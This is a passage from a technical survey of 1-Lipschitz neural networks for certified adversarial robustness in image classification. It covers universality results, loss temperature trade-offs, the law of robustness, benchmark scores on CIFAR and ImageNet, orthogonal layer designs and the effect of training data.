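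Suppose a universal architecture provides a 1-Lipschitz network within ε of f. The network's output is at least r − ε on A and at most −(r − ε) on B, so it certifies a radius of at least r − ε at every point of both classes.

For example, let class A be the point 0 and class B the points −1 and 1, so that r = ½. Between −1 and 1, f(x) = ½ − |x|. Goujon's recipe gives constrained ReLU networks that compute a|x| with a slope a below 1. The score a(½ − |x|) classifies all three points correctly, its error is (1 − a)/2, and it certifies a radius of a/2:

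| Hidden ReLU layers | Slope a | Accuracy | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 100% | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 100% | 0.36 |
| 14 | 0.86 | 100% | 0.43 |
| 30 | 0.93 | 100% | 0.46 |

Greater depth nearly doubles the radius here without changing the accuracy. Under the ∞-norm constraint, a ReLU network's radius is at most 0.25 at every depth because of the limit on bending.

The result extends to more than two classes. In the maximum norm, each class's score can be minus the distance to that class, as in the nearest-neighbour classifier for logical OR. In the Euclidean norm, a different target gives the full radius, though the argument for this doesn't appear in these papers. The target sends every point of class k to the vector with √2 r in position k and zeros elsewhere. Any two of these vectors are 2r apart, which is no more than the distance between the classes, so the map is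 1-Lipschitz on the data. Kirszbraun's theorem extends it to the whole space without increasing its Lipschitz constant. The gap between the top two scores is √2 r, so the certified radius is r. An approximation within ε certifies r − ε. This step relies on Goujon's theorem for several outputs.

### How the loss trades accuracy for margin

Béthune and colleagues prove a related theorem for any binary classifier whose two regions are closed sets. The signed distance to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, is a 1-Lipschitz score that gives the same predictions as the classifier and has slope 1 almost everywhere. Its certificate at each input is the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example, so no other score with the same predictions can have larger certificates. The boundary can be arbitrarily intricate. As a demonstration, they trained a constrained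 network to fit the signed distance to a four-step approximation of the Koch snowflake, a fractal curve.

To extend their result from functions to networks, they used Anil and colleagues' theorem on GroupSort networks. The networks in their experiments had orthogonal weight matrices, and Goujon's later theorem implies that such networks are universal on bounded domains.

If constrained networks can have any boundary, it needs explaining why they are usually less accurate. Béthune and colleagues put much of the blame on the loss that people train them with. For a label y of 1 or −1 and a score f, the cross-entropy loss is

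log(1 + exp(−τyf)),

where τ is a number called the temperature, which most software sets to 1. A network without constraints can keep reducing this loss by scaling up its scores. Béthune and colleagues prove that its Lipschitz constant grows without limit as the training loss approaches zero. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot do this, so the temperature matters. With τ = 1, a correct score of 0.1 has a loss of 0.64 and an incorrect score of −0.1 has a loss of 0.74, so the loss barely penalizes the mistake. With τ = 100, the two losses are 0.00005 and 10.

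At low temperatures, the loss is close to log 2 − τyf/2. Minimizing it then means maximizing the average of yf, which is the same problem as estimating a Wasserstein distance. The solution has the largest possible average certificate, counting certificates for wrong answers as negative, but Béthune and colleagues prove that its error can come arbitrarily close to 50% even when the classes don't overlap.

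Suppose, for example, that two equally common classes lie on a line. The positive class has 90% of its mass at 0 and 10% at 2.5, and the negative class has 90% at 2 and 10% at 1.

- The 1-Lipschitz function with the largest average certificate falls with slope 1 from 0 to 2 and then rises. Its values at 0, 1, 2 and 2.5 are 0, −1, −2 and −1.5. The positive point at 2.5 scores lower than the negative point at 1, so no threshold classifies both correctly. The best accuracy is 95%, and the average certificate is 0.875.
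- The distance-based function classifies everything correctly, but its average certificate is only 0.375.

Both functions are 1-Lipschitz, so the choice between them does not depend on expressive power. A low temperature favours the first, and a high temperature favours functions like the second.

Béthune and colleagues found the same trade-off on CIFAR-10. They trained one architecture, with 1.6 million parameters and no data augmentation, at six temperatures. These are the accuracies on images that they didn't use for training:

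| Temperature | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62.8% | 30.8% | 10.0% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 62.1% | 42.9% | 25.5% | 13.1% |
| 2 | 56.8% | 44.6% | 33.0% | 23.1% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 43.3% | 36.2% | 29.3% |
| 0.5 | 45.0% | 39.8% | 34.8% | 30.4% |
| 0.25 | 40.6% | 37.0% | 33.5% | 29.7% |

The best temperature falls from 8 for clean accuracy to 2, 1 and 0.5 for the three radii. A comparison at a single temperature can therefore understate how accurate a constrained architecture can be.

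Part of the loss of certified accuracy at high temperatures comes from loose certificates. At τ = 8, an attack that searched for adversarial examples within 36/255 left 52.5% of the answers correct, while the certificates covered 30.8%. At τ = 0.25, the figures were 39.5% and 37.0%. The attack may have missed some adversarial examples, but at τ = 8 the network's score probably rises much more slowly than the distance to its boundary. A better score could tighten the certificates without changing any predictions. For several classes, the construction of Béthune and colleagues certifies at least 1/√2, or about 71%, of the distance to the boundary.

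A smaller network of theirs, with other settings, reached 88.2% clean accuracy. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) later built a single 1-Lipschitz architecture that reached either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy at radius 36/255, depending on the loss. This supports the claim that the loss sets the balance between clean and certified accuracy. But no setting gave both results at once, and the theorems about separated classes suggest that a better classifier should exist.

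### How far apart the classes of image datasets are

Those theorems apply to real images only if the classes are far enough apart. Yang and colleagues measured the distance from each image to the closest training image of another class, using the maximum norm and pixel values between 0 and 1. The table gives the smallest such distances. SVHN consists of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains some of the classes from ImageNet, a large photo collection.

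| Dataset | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Usual perturbation size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three of 73,257 training images, because two were identical but had different labels and one was very noisy. The exceptions in Restricted ImageNet were three pairs of duplicates and two noisy images.

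The distance-based classifier certifies half of these distances on the training images. For CIFAR-10 that is 0.106, more than three times the usual perturbation size of 0.031. A constrained network could differ from the ideal scores by up to 0.075 and still certify 0.031 at every training image. In this norm, MaxMin networks are universal, so large enough ones can come this close to the ideal scores, but no theorem guarantees the same for ReLU networks.

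Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy isn't inherent in these datasets. They tested several robust training methods and found large gaps between training and test accuracy. Dropout, a standard method against overfitting, reduced the gaps in some cases. *OCCAM* (2024) also reports well-separated classes for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, but it measures distances between features that trained networks extract. Two images can have very different features and still be close in pixel space, so this result is little evidence about certificates.

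### Overlapping classes

A finite sample can have well-separated classes even if the underlying distributions overlap. In that case, no classifier can reach 100% certified accuracy on new data.

Suppose that two equally common classes on a line follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1, centred at −1 and 1. The best classifier predicts the class from the sign of x and is correct 84% of the time. We can bound certified accuracy at radius ρ by shifting every point a distance ρ towards the other class, right for the left-hand class and left for the right-hand class. If a classifier is correct at a point and certifies radius ρ there, it is still correct after the shift. Its certified accuracy is therefore at most its clean accuracy on the shifted data, whose centres are at ±(1 − ρ). The best clean accuracy on those data is 69% for ρ = 0.5 and 50% for ρ = 1. The function f(x) = x reaches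 these limits, so a more expressive architecture wouldn't improve certified accuracy.

The same two classes can be given 3,072 coordinates, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has, with independent noise of standard deviation 1 in each and centres still 2 apart. Two random points are then typically about 78 apart, and even the closest pairs in a sample of 50,000 are about 70 apart. The distance-based function built from this sample certifies a radius of about 35 at every training point. But no classifier gets more than 84% of new points right, or more than 50% at radius 1. The distances from test points to training points are just as large, so measurements like those of Yang and colleagues can't rule out overlap.

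Yang and colleagues accept that their measurements don't imply perfect accuracy on the underlying distribution. They argue that images of different classes can only rarely come very close, since none do in the test sets. The Gaussian example weakens this argument, because its classes overlap heavily although no two sample points are close. Prach and Lampert give a better reason to think overlap isn't the main problem. People usually recognize the objects in such images, and tiny perturbations don't change their answers, so an accurate and robust classifier exists.

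### Fitting the training set is not enough

Prach and Lampert also tested whether constrained networks are expressive enough to fit CIFAR-10 robustly. They trained for 3,000 passes without data augmentation, using a loss that rewards large margins. A fully connected network reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training set at radius 1, about seven times the usual radius of 36/255. This implies that nearly all training images of different classes are at least 2 apart in the Euclidean norm. The network did much worse on test images at every radius. They conclude that capacity is not the current bottleneck, though much larger datasets might need larger networks.

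In an even more extreme experiment, Béthune and colleagues assigned random labels to the training images of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. A constrained network with two hidden layers learned 99.8% of the labels and certified 91% at radius 36/255. Its accuracy on new images was 1%, the same as guessing. A certificate on a training image therefore does not show whether the network has learned a general rule.

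Prach and Lampert prove that robust learning can fail even when a perfect robust classifier exists and ordinary learning is easy. In their construction, every coordinate except the last is randomly 1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label of 1 or −1 to each combination of these coordinates. The last coordinate is the label multiplied by a tiny number δ. Its sign is enough for perfect clean accuracy, but a perturbation of size δ can erase it. A robust classifier therefore has to use the other coordinates, which can separate the classes perfectly because different combinations are at least 2 apart. But each label is independent of the rest, so a learner can only guess the labels of combinations missing from the training set. For 50,000 training points, the construction has 23 coordinates and about 4.2 million combinations, and any learning method has an average robust accuracy below 51%.

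CIFAR-10 resembles this construction to some extent. Prach and Lampert split its images into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. Removing the first 512 components leaves only about 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network still reached about 85% test accuracy. Such faint features are of little use to a robust classifier. The first 16 components contain about 72% of the variance, but an ordinary network trained on them reached only about 43% test accuracy. When they removed only components 17 to 512, ordinary training still gave 86%, while certified accuracy was 35%.

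Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) had already shown in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the algorithm or model. In their Gaussian data model, as Prach and Lampert summarize it, one example is enough for an accurate classifier, while the number needed for robustness in the maximum norm grows roughly with the square root of the dimension. In Prach and Lampert's own construction, the number needed for robustness grows exponentially.

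The growth is also exponential if we know only that the true score is 1-Lipschitz. For any labeling of points at least 2m apart, the distance-based construction gives a 1-Lipschitz function that fits the labels with a margin of m. A ball of radius 1 in d dimensions has room for at least (1/(2m))ᵈ such points. For m = 0.1 and d = 10, that is 9.8 million points. Knowing the labels of a million of them would not restrict the labels of the other 8.8 million.

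Béthune and colleagues prove that, for a given margin, there is a finite limit on how many points 1-Lipschitz functions can label in every possible way. The limit doesn't depend on the network's size, and they infer that one can enlarge a 1-Lipschitz network without risking overfitting if the margin is large enough. In practice the guarantee is weak, because for inputs with thousands of dimensions the limit is far larger than any dataset. Prach and Lampert's networks overfitted with a certified radius of 1.

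Real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) cites estimates of slightly more than 10 dimensions for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. But with 40 dimensions and a margin of 0.1, the count above is still about 10²⁸, so the labels must also follow a simpler rule than the Lipschitz condition alone requires. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) proves that a robust ReLU classifier can need exponentially many parameters even for well-separated classes, but notes that real data may have structure that makes the task easier.

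### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke give a lower limit on the size of a network that fits noisy labels smoothly. Suppose that there are n training examples with d inputs each, and that the network has p parameters. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The labels are noisy. Even the best prediction from the input has a mean squared error of σ², which is above zero.
- The parameters are bounded by some power of n and d, and small changes to them change the function only slightly.
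- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of a moderate number of distributions that do. This means that a function with Lipschitz constant L differs from its average by more than t with a probability of at most 2exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), for some constant c.

Uniform distributions on a sphere of radius 1 satisfy the third condition. With c = 1 and d = 3,072, a 1-Lipschitz function has a less than one in a million chance of differing from its average by more than 0.1. In high dimensions, such a function is therefore nearly constant on this data.

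The law states that if the mean squared error on the training set is at most σ² − ε, then with high probability

Lip(f) ≥ C · (ε/σ) · √(nd/p),

where C is a constant, apart from logarithmic factors.

The idea of the proof is simplest for random labels of 1 and −1. To fit the labels, a given function with Lipschitz constant L must be far from its average at a large share of the n examples. By isoperimetry, this has probability about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants in the exponent. A class with p bounded parameters contains roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. If p is much smaller than nd/L², it is very unlikely that any of them fits, so a fit needs L² to be at least about nd/p.

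This also limits certificates. If a 1-Lipschitz score has a margin of m at every training point, dividing it by m gives a function that fits labels of 1 and −1 with a Lipschitz constant of 1/m. So on noisy labels, m can be at most about √(p/(nd)). For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, nd ≈ 154 million, so with 1.5 million parameters the margin could be at most about 0.1, for inputs of length 1 and ignoring the unknown constants. Smooth fitting needs about nd parameters, and Bubeck and Sellke show that n(d + 1) are enough on a sphere, by placing a separate bump on each example. Their general bound weakens with depth, but only slightly if the product of the norms is controlled, as it is under the layer-wise constraint.

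Bubeck and Sellke also compare the law with experiments, in a discussion they call highly speculative. For MNIST, with an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law suggests 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters. In earlier experiments by other researchers, robust accuracy jumped at about 2 × 10⁵ parameters and kept rising up to 3 × 10⁶. For ImageNet, they estimate 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, about a hundred times more than robustly trained networks had in 2021.

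The law assumes that the labels are noisy. Without noise, a small and smooth classifier could be perfectly accurate, as Bubeck and Sellke acknowledge, so the law doesn't prove that current networks are too small for benchmarks with clean labels. They suggest treating the difficult part of a dataset as noise, but this is an interpretation and not part of the theorem. The law also doesn't apply if training stops before the network fits the noise.

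Later work has relaxed the other assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that for arbitrary bounded distributions, the Lipschitz constant must grow at least as fast as n^(1/d). This bound is very weak for images, since n^(1/d) is only about 1.004 when n = 50,000 and d = 3,072. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) extends the law to log-concave distributions, which include uniform distributions on convex sets.

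*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes the bound on the parameters for networks with one hidden layer and piecewise linear activations. If such a network has m hidden units, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of order √(n/m), up to a logarithmic factor. The proof uses the fact that kinks along different hyperplanes cannot cancel, so the network's Lipschitz constant limits the size of each kink, however large the original weights are. The result therefore also applies to networks that are 1-Lipschitz as a whole but not layer by layer. It does not extend to networks with more hidden layers. Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with unbounded weights that violate the law, though the layer-wise constraint excludes these networks.

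The law is about fitting the training set, and Bubeck and Sellke called its relation to robustness on new data a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, take up this problem. They show that if a function with Lipschitz constant L has a mean squared training error of R, its robust error at radius ρ is higher on new data than on the training set by at least

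σ² − (√R + Lρ)².

For example, with σ² = 0.1, R = 0.02 and Lρ = 0.1, the gap between the error on new data and the training error is at least 0.04. The error on new data cannot fall below σ², while a network that fits the noise has a smaller training error. The bound doesn't contain the number of parameters, so a network can be large enough to fit noisy labels smoothly and still have this gap.

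## Accuracy of certified classifiers on image benchmarks

The best classifiers with 1-Lipschitz layers now come close to ordinary networks in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but they are still well behind on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, they can certify only some of their correct answers.

Most papers report Euclidean certificates at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, with pixel values scaled between 0 and 1. A perturbation of length 36/255 can change one colour value of one pixel by 36 levels out of 255, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.65 levels each.

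### Current scores

Two recent networks have raised the scores. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced BRONet, and *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled a different design to two billion parameters. The table gives test accuracy in percent. "Generated" means that the training set also included images generated by a diffusion model.

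| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
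| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 million | No | 54.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 20.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 61.6 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 27.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 21.6 |
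| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

A small unconstrained network that Prach and Lampert trained on CIFAR-10 reached 94% clean accuracy without generated images. LipNeXt's clean accuracy of 92.7% is 1.3 points lower, but its certified accuracy is 11 points below its clean accuracy at the smallest radius and 37 points below it at the largest. ResNet-50, an unconstrained network from 2015 with about 25 million parameters, classifies roughly 76% of ImageNet images correctly, while LipNeXt reaches 57% with about 80 times as many parameters.

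Hu and colleagues also trained a separate ImageNet model for certificates at radius 1. It has a clean accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4%, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for LiResNet, an earlier Lipschitz network.

Radius 1 is a common choice in work on randomized smoothing, the main alternative for Euclidean certificates. Smoothing takes any classifier, adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, and outputs the most frequent answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the two most frequent classes have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the certified radius is

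½σ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 1/8, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.16, slightly more than 36/255.

Smoothing puts no Lipschitz constraint on the base classifier, so it can use the strongest networks available. In *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) credit smoothing with state-of-the-art robustness when a denoising step precedes the classifier, but note that it can take up to 100,000 evaluations per image. Its certificates can be wrong because they rely on estimated probabilities. Hu and colleagues put the usual error rate below 0.1% and point out that most evaluations of smoothing cover at most 1,000 test images. They list no smoothing scores beside their own, and a fair comparison would need the same images and radius.

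### How the layers stay orthogonal

Both networks use orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve length. BRONet computes each matrix from a smaller, unconstrained matrix V:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

This is a reflection that reverses every vector in the span of V's columns and leaves perpendicular vectors unchanged. If V is the column (1, 1), for example, W sends (s, t) to (−t, −s). Training can change V freely, because W is orthogonal whenever the columns of V are linearly independent. For convolutions, which apply the same small grid of weights at every position of an image, BRONet applies the formula separately to each frequency after a Fourier transform.

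One such layer can't produce every orthogonal matrix, because W is always symmetric. For example, W can't be a rotation by 90 degrees, although two reflections in a row can produce that rotation. Lai and colleagues acknowledge the restriction and report that deep networks of these layers do as well as networks with other orthogonal layers.

LipNeXt starts from orthogonal matrices and changes them only by small rotations. Each training step multiplies the matrix by exp(A), where A is skew-symmetric (its transpose is −A), which makes exp(A) orthogonal. In two dimensions, A has the entries t and −t off the diagonal, and exp(A) is a rotation by the angle t.

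Computing a matrix exponential is slow, but the steps are small enough to use I + A + ½A² instead. For t = 0.01 this changes lengths by about one part in a billion. These errors add up, so after every pass through the data Hu and colleagues replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. The approximation saves a lot of time. On the same hardware, a pass through ImageNet takes 8.9 minutes for a LipNeXt with a billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for BRONet with 86 million.

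LipNeXt also uses no convolutions. Hu and colleagues observed that a convolution that acts on a single channel and preserves length can only shift the image and perhaps change its sign, provided the grid of weights is small compared with the image. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel in each direction and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, the network cannot compare neighbouring pixels before the final pooling. This loss of expressive power lowers its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%, and its certified accuracy at 36/255 from 73.2% to 53.6%.

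With the software library described in *Orthogonium* (2026), orthogonal layers can run at ImageNet scale with a slowdown of only about 10% compared with unconstrained convolutions.

### Layer type and computing time

The record scores come from networks that differ in size, loss, data and training time, so they don't show which of these matters. Prach and colleagues compared seven types of layer in the same architecture, with the same loss and 24 hours of training on one GPU. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay for each type. The table gives each type's best certified accuracy at 36/255 among four model sizes, from about 1.5 million to 100 million parameters.

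| Layer | How it limits the norm | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | Exponential of a skew-symmetric convolution | 66.3% | 34.9% |
| CPL | Residual layer that folds its input | 65.2% | 33.2% |
| LOT | V(VᵀV)^(−1/2), which is orthogonal | 64.6% | 32.5% |
| SLL | Like CPL, with a different bound on the norm | 62.8% | 30.5% |
| AOL | Rescales the columns until the spectral norm is at most 1 | 61.5% | 31.4% |
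| BCOP | Builds a convolution from several orthogonal matrices | 61.5% | 31.2% |
| Cayley | (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ with A skew-symmetric | 61.1% | 30.5% |

The best and worst layers are about five percentage points apart on CIFAR-10. The ranking varies by dataset. LOT comes first on Tiny ImageNet, and CPL comes first on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, where it certifies 82.4% of images.

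Prach and colleagues think the differences come mainly from how easily a layer can pass its input through unchanged. SOC, CPL and SLL all contain a term that copies the input, and LOT and AOL start training as the identity. BCOP and Cayley do neither. This explanation concerns how the layers train. For fully connected layers, expressive power can't explain AOL's low position, because AOL's rescaling leaves orthogonal matrices unchanged, so it can produce all of them. Prach and colleagues found no sign of vanishing gradients in layers that shrink some vectors.

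After 24 hours of training, the second-largest models usually did better than the largest, which completed fewer passes over the training data in that time. Scores from a fixed amount of compute are therefore weak evidence of what the largest architecture can represent.

Lai and colleagues made a similar comparison with generated images and their own loss. Seven layer types in nearly the same architecture had certified accuracies between 76.4% and 78.3% on CIFAR-10. Adding the generated images made much more difference than the choice of layer.

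### Model size

Hu and colleagues varied LipNeXt's size on 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The certified accuracies here are at radius 1.

| Layers | Width | Parameters, roughly | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1,024 | 64 million | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 32 | 2,048 | 256 million | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 32 | 4,096 | 1 billion | 51.7% | 30.0% |
| 8 | 2,048 | 64 million | 30.7% | 22.4% |
| 128 | 2,048 | 1 billion | 47.5% | 26.8% |
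| 8 | 8,192 | 1 billion | 49.5% | 28.6% |

Widening the network until it has 16 times as many parameters adds about 7 points of certified accuracy. Deepening it by the same factor adds about 4, and nearly all of that gain comes before 64 layers. But the trend with depth is uncertain, because the paper lists the network with 128 layers and width 2,048 twice, with different scores. The second listing gives 50.1% and 28.9%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

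Certified accuracy still improves at the largest network size. On the full dataset, doubling the parameters from one to two billion raised it slightly, from 40.3% to 41.2% at radius 36/255 and from 21.1% to 22.4% at radius 1. These gains could come from greater expressive power, but larger networks are also often easier to train, and the test scores don't separate the two effects.

On CIFAR-10, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters without training on generated images raised its clean accuracy by 3.5 points and its certified accuracy at 36/255 by 2 points, but lowered its certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the decline in still larger models to robust overfitting, in which a network fits large margins on its training images that don't carry over to new ones. In principle, a larger LipNeXt can represent every function a smaller one can,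 so training must have produced a worse function.

### The loss

Ordinary cross-entropy loss does little to increase a 1-Lipschitz network's margins, so most certified classifiers use a modified version. This loss subtracts an offset from the score of the correct class and divides all the scores by a temperature, which is the inverse of τ in the last section. A certificate at 36/255 requires a lead of √2 · 36/255, about 0.2. Prach and colleagues set the offset to twice that, 0.4, and the temperature to 0.25. With two classes, the correct class then gets a probability of only 0.31 for an image with a lead of 0.2 and 0.92 for an image with a lead of 1, so training mainly increases the lead of the first image.

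Training with a low temperature is equivalent to training a steeper network with ordinary cross-entropy. For example, dividing a 1-Lipschitz network's scores by a temperature of 0.25 gives a function with a Lipschitz constant of up to 4. *LiST* (2026) proposes a training method that makes this relation explicit.

Lai and colleagues added logit annealing, which multiplies the loss of each image by (1 − p)^β, where p is the probability of the correct class and β is a positive setting. With β = 1, the two images above keep 69% and 8% of their losses. Training can then focus less on images with large margins and more on the rest. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius rose from 0.258 with cross-entropy to 0.284.

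Their ImageNet experiments added the improvements one at a time, starting from LiResNet:

| Change | Clean | 36/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3% | 35.3% | 16.9% |
| Logit annealing | 47.8% | 36.6% | 18.7% |
| Also a pooling step that preserves length | 48.8% | 37.1% | 18.8% |
| Also the new orthogonal layer | 49.3% | 37.6% | 19.6% |

The loss made the largest difference to certified accuracy at both radii, although no step added as much as 2 points. It was less useful on CIFAR-10, where it raised BRONet's certified accuracy from 70.2% to 70.6% at radius 36/255 but lowered it from 43.0% to 42.5% at 108/255.

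These are refinements of losses that already aim for large margins. Using a loss that ignores margin size has a far larger effect. Prach and Lampert trained a network to 93.2% clean accuracy, but its certified accuracy at 36/255 was 0.0%. They had divided the scores by the scores' standard deviation before computing the loss, so scaling up all the scores did not reduce it. Adding 0.1 to the divisor made the loss depend on scale and gave the same architecture the 61.7% certified accuracy, with 76.8% clean accuracy. LipNeXt with generated images has a clean accuracy close to 93.2% and a certified accuracy far above 61.7%, so the trade-off seen in one architecture isn't a general limit.

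### Training data

The amount of data has a larger and more regular effect. Prach and Lampert trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, making more passes over the smaller ones to keep total computation the same. Each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by about 5 points. Certified accuracy grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of images, except near the level of guessing, where the CIFAR-100 curve starts out almost flat, and near 100%, where the MNIST curve flattens.

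They suggest a reason. Suppose that a prediction depends only on the few training images closest to the test image. The chance that the n-th training image is among them is proportional to 1/n. Going from n to 2n images therefore adds about

1/(n + 1) + … + 1/(2n) ≈ 0.69

times a constant, whatever n is. Each doubling can then improve the prediction by about the same amount.

If the trend on CIFAR-10 continued, raising certified accuracy from 62% to 94%, the clean accuracy of an ordinary network, would take 6.4 doublings of the training set, or about 4 million images. The true number is probably higher, because the curve flattens near the top. Giving every test image a close neighbour would take far more images. From the distances between images, Prach and Lampert estimate that CIFAR-10 has about 28 effective dimensions, and that it would take 10³¹ images for the nearest neighbour to typically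 be about 1 away.

More computation on the same images helped much less, and the gains shrank as training went on. The architecture mattered little. After long training, a fully connected network and a convolutional one had very similar certified accuracy, although convolutions greatly improve ordinary image classifiers.

Training on generated images also tests this idea. It raised the certified accuracy of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 79.2% at 36/255 and from 43.3% to 54.9% at 108/255. Doubling the network's size as well added another 2.5 points at 36/255 and 0.9 points at 108/255. On ImageNet, which already has 1.28 million training photographs, adding 2 million generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy at 36/255 by only 3.1 points.

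The generated images seem to help less than real ones. Lai and colleagues added 4 million of them to CIFAR-10, making the training set about 81 times as large. At 5 points per doubling, this would add about 32 points, but BRONet gained 7.7. Prach and Lampert also found diminishing returns when they added generated images without enlarging the network, and mention lower image quality as a possible cause. Generated images can also carry information from outside the benchmark. Prach and Lampert report that the generated images for an earlier record-holding network were filtered with a model trained on 940 million other images.

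### Training accuracy and test accuracy

Comparing training with test accuracy is the most direct way to tell whether a network fails to fit its data or fails to generalize. Prach and Lampert give both for CIFAR-10:

| Network and measure | Training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, clean accuracy | 100% | 94% |
| 1-Lipschitz network, certified accuracy at 36/255 | 93% | 62% |

The 1-Lipschitz network reaches 93% certified accuracy on the training set but only 62% on the test set, so most of its errors on the test set come from the 31-point gap between training and new images. The 7 points it loses on the training set aren't a firm limit, since the networks from the last section that were trained without data augmentation fitted almost the whole training set.

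Researchers had earlier tended towards the opposite view. In 2023, Prach and Lampert wrote that 1-Lipschitz networks generally seem to have more trouble fitting the training data than generalizing. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2024) described the leading methods as more prone to underfitting than overfitting. Prach and Lampert later noted that robust overfitting seems to require many passes over the training data, so the length of training may explain much of the disagreement.

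Lai and colleagues also argue that 1-Lipschitz networks have too little capacity, and they support this with a theorem. It states that the average margin loss on the training set is, with high probability, at least

(probability of an error) − 2R − (a small sampling term).

R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a class can match random signs. For 1-Lipschitz networks, the paper bounds R by the average length of the inputs divided by the margin τ. A low R would raise the training loss.

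For CIFAR-10, the bound is too weak to support that conclusion. An image has a length of about 14 after the mean colour is subtracted, so at a margin of 0.2, which certifies a radius of 36/255, the bound on R is about 70. But R can never exceed 1, because the margin loss lies between 0 and 1. Stronger evidence comes from the experiments in which constrained networks learned random labels or fitted CIFAR-10 with large margins, and it suggests the opposite. The new loss may still help, as its designers argue, because a network of limited size has to accept smaller margins on some images to get larger ones on others.

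This evidence does not establish why LipNeXt's certified accuracy is low on ImageNet. The LipNeXt tables contain no training accuracy, so the cause could be capacity, training or generalization. Certified accuracy improves steadily with model size, which suggests that capacity, training or both play a part.

### Attention and transformers

The tables above do not include transformers, the architecture behind most large language models. Their central operation, attention, replaces each token (an element of the input, such as a patch of an image) with a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights come from products of tokens, so the output changes faster as the tokens' values grow.

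A small example shows the effect. Take three tokens that are single numbers, t, s and −s, and let the weight of each token in the first average be proportional to exp(t × token). At t = 0 all the weights are equal and the average is 0. The slope of this average with respect to t is

(1 + 2s²)/3,

which is 1 for s = 1 and 67 for s = 10. No Lipschitz constant holds for all s. If the tokens are bounded, attention does have a finite constant, but it can be very large.

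Brau and colleagues describe several ways to make transformers Lipschitz. One replaces the product of two tokens with their negative squared distance, which makes attention Lipschitz, but the bound worsens with sequence length. The LipsFormer transformer instead uses a scaled cosine similarity and replaces layer normalization, whose slope becomes unbounded when a token's entries are nearly equal. These designs have helped more with stabilizing training than with certification. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

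LipNeXt borrows the overall layout of these models but replaces attention with shifts. The universality theorems do not rely on attention, so omitting attention does not prevent a large enough network from approximating any 1-Lipschitz function. The omission could still make good functions harder to find or require a larger network.

### Certificates in the maximum norm
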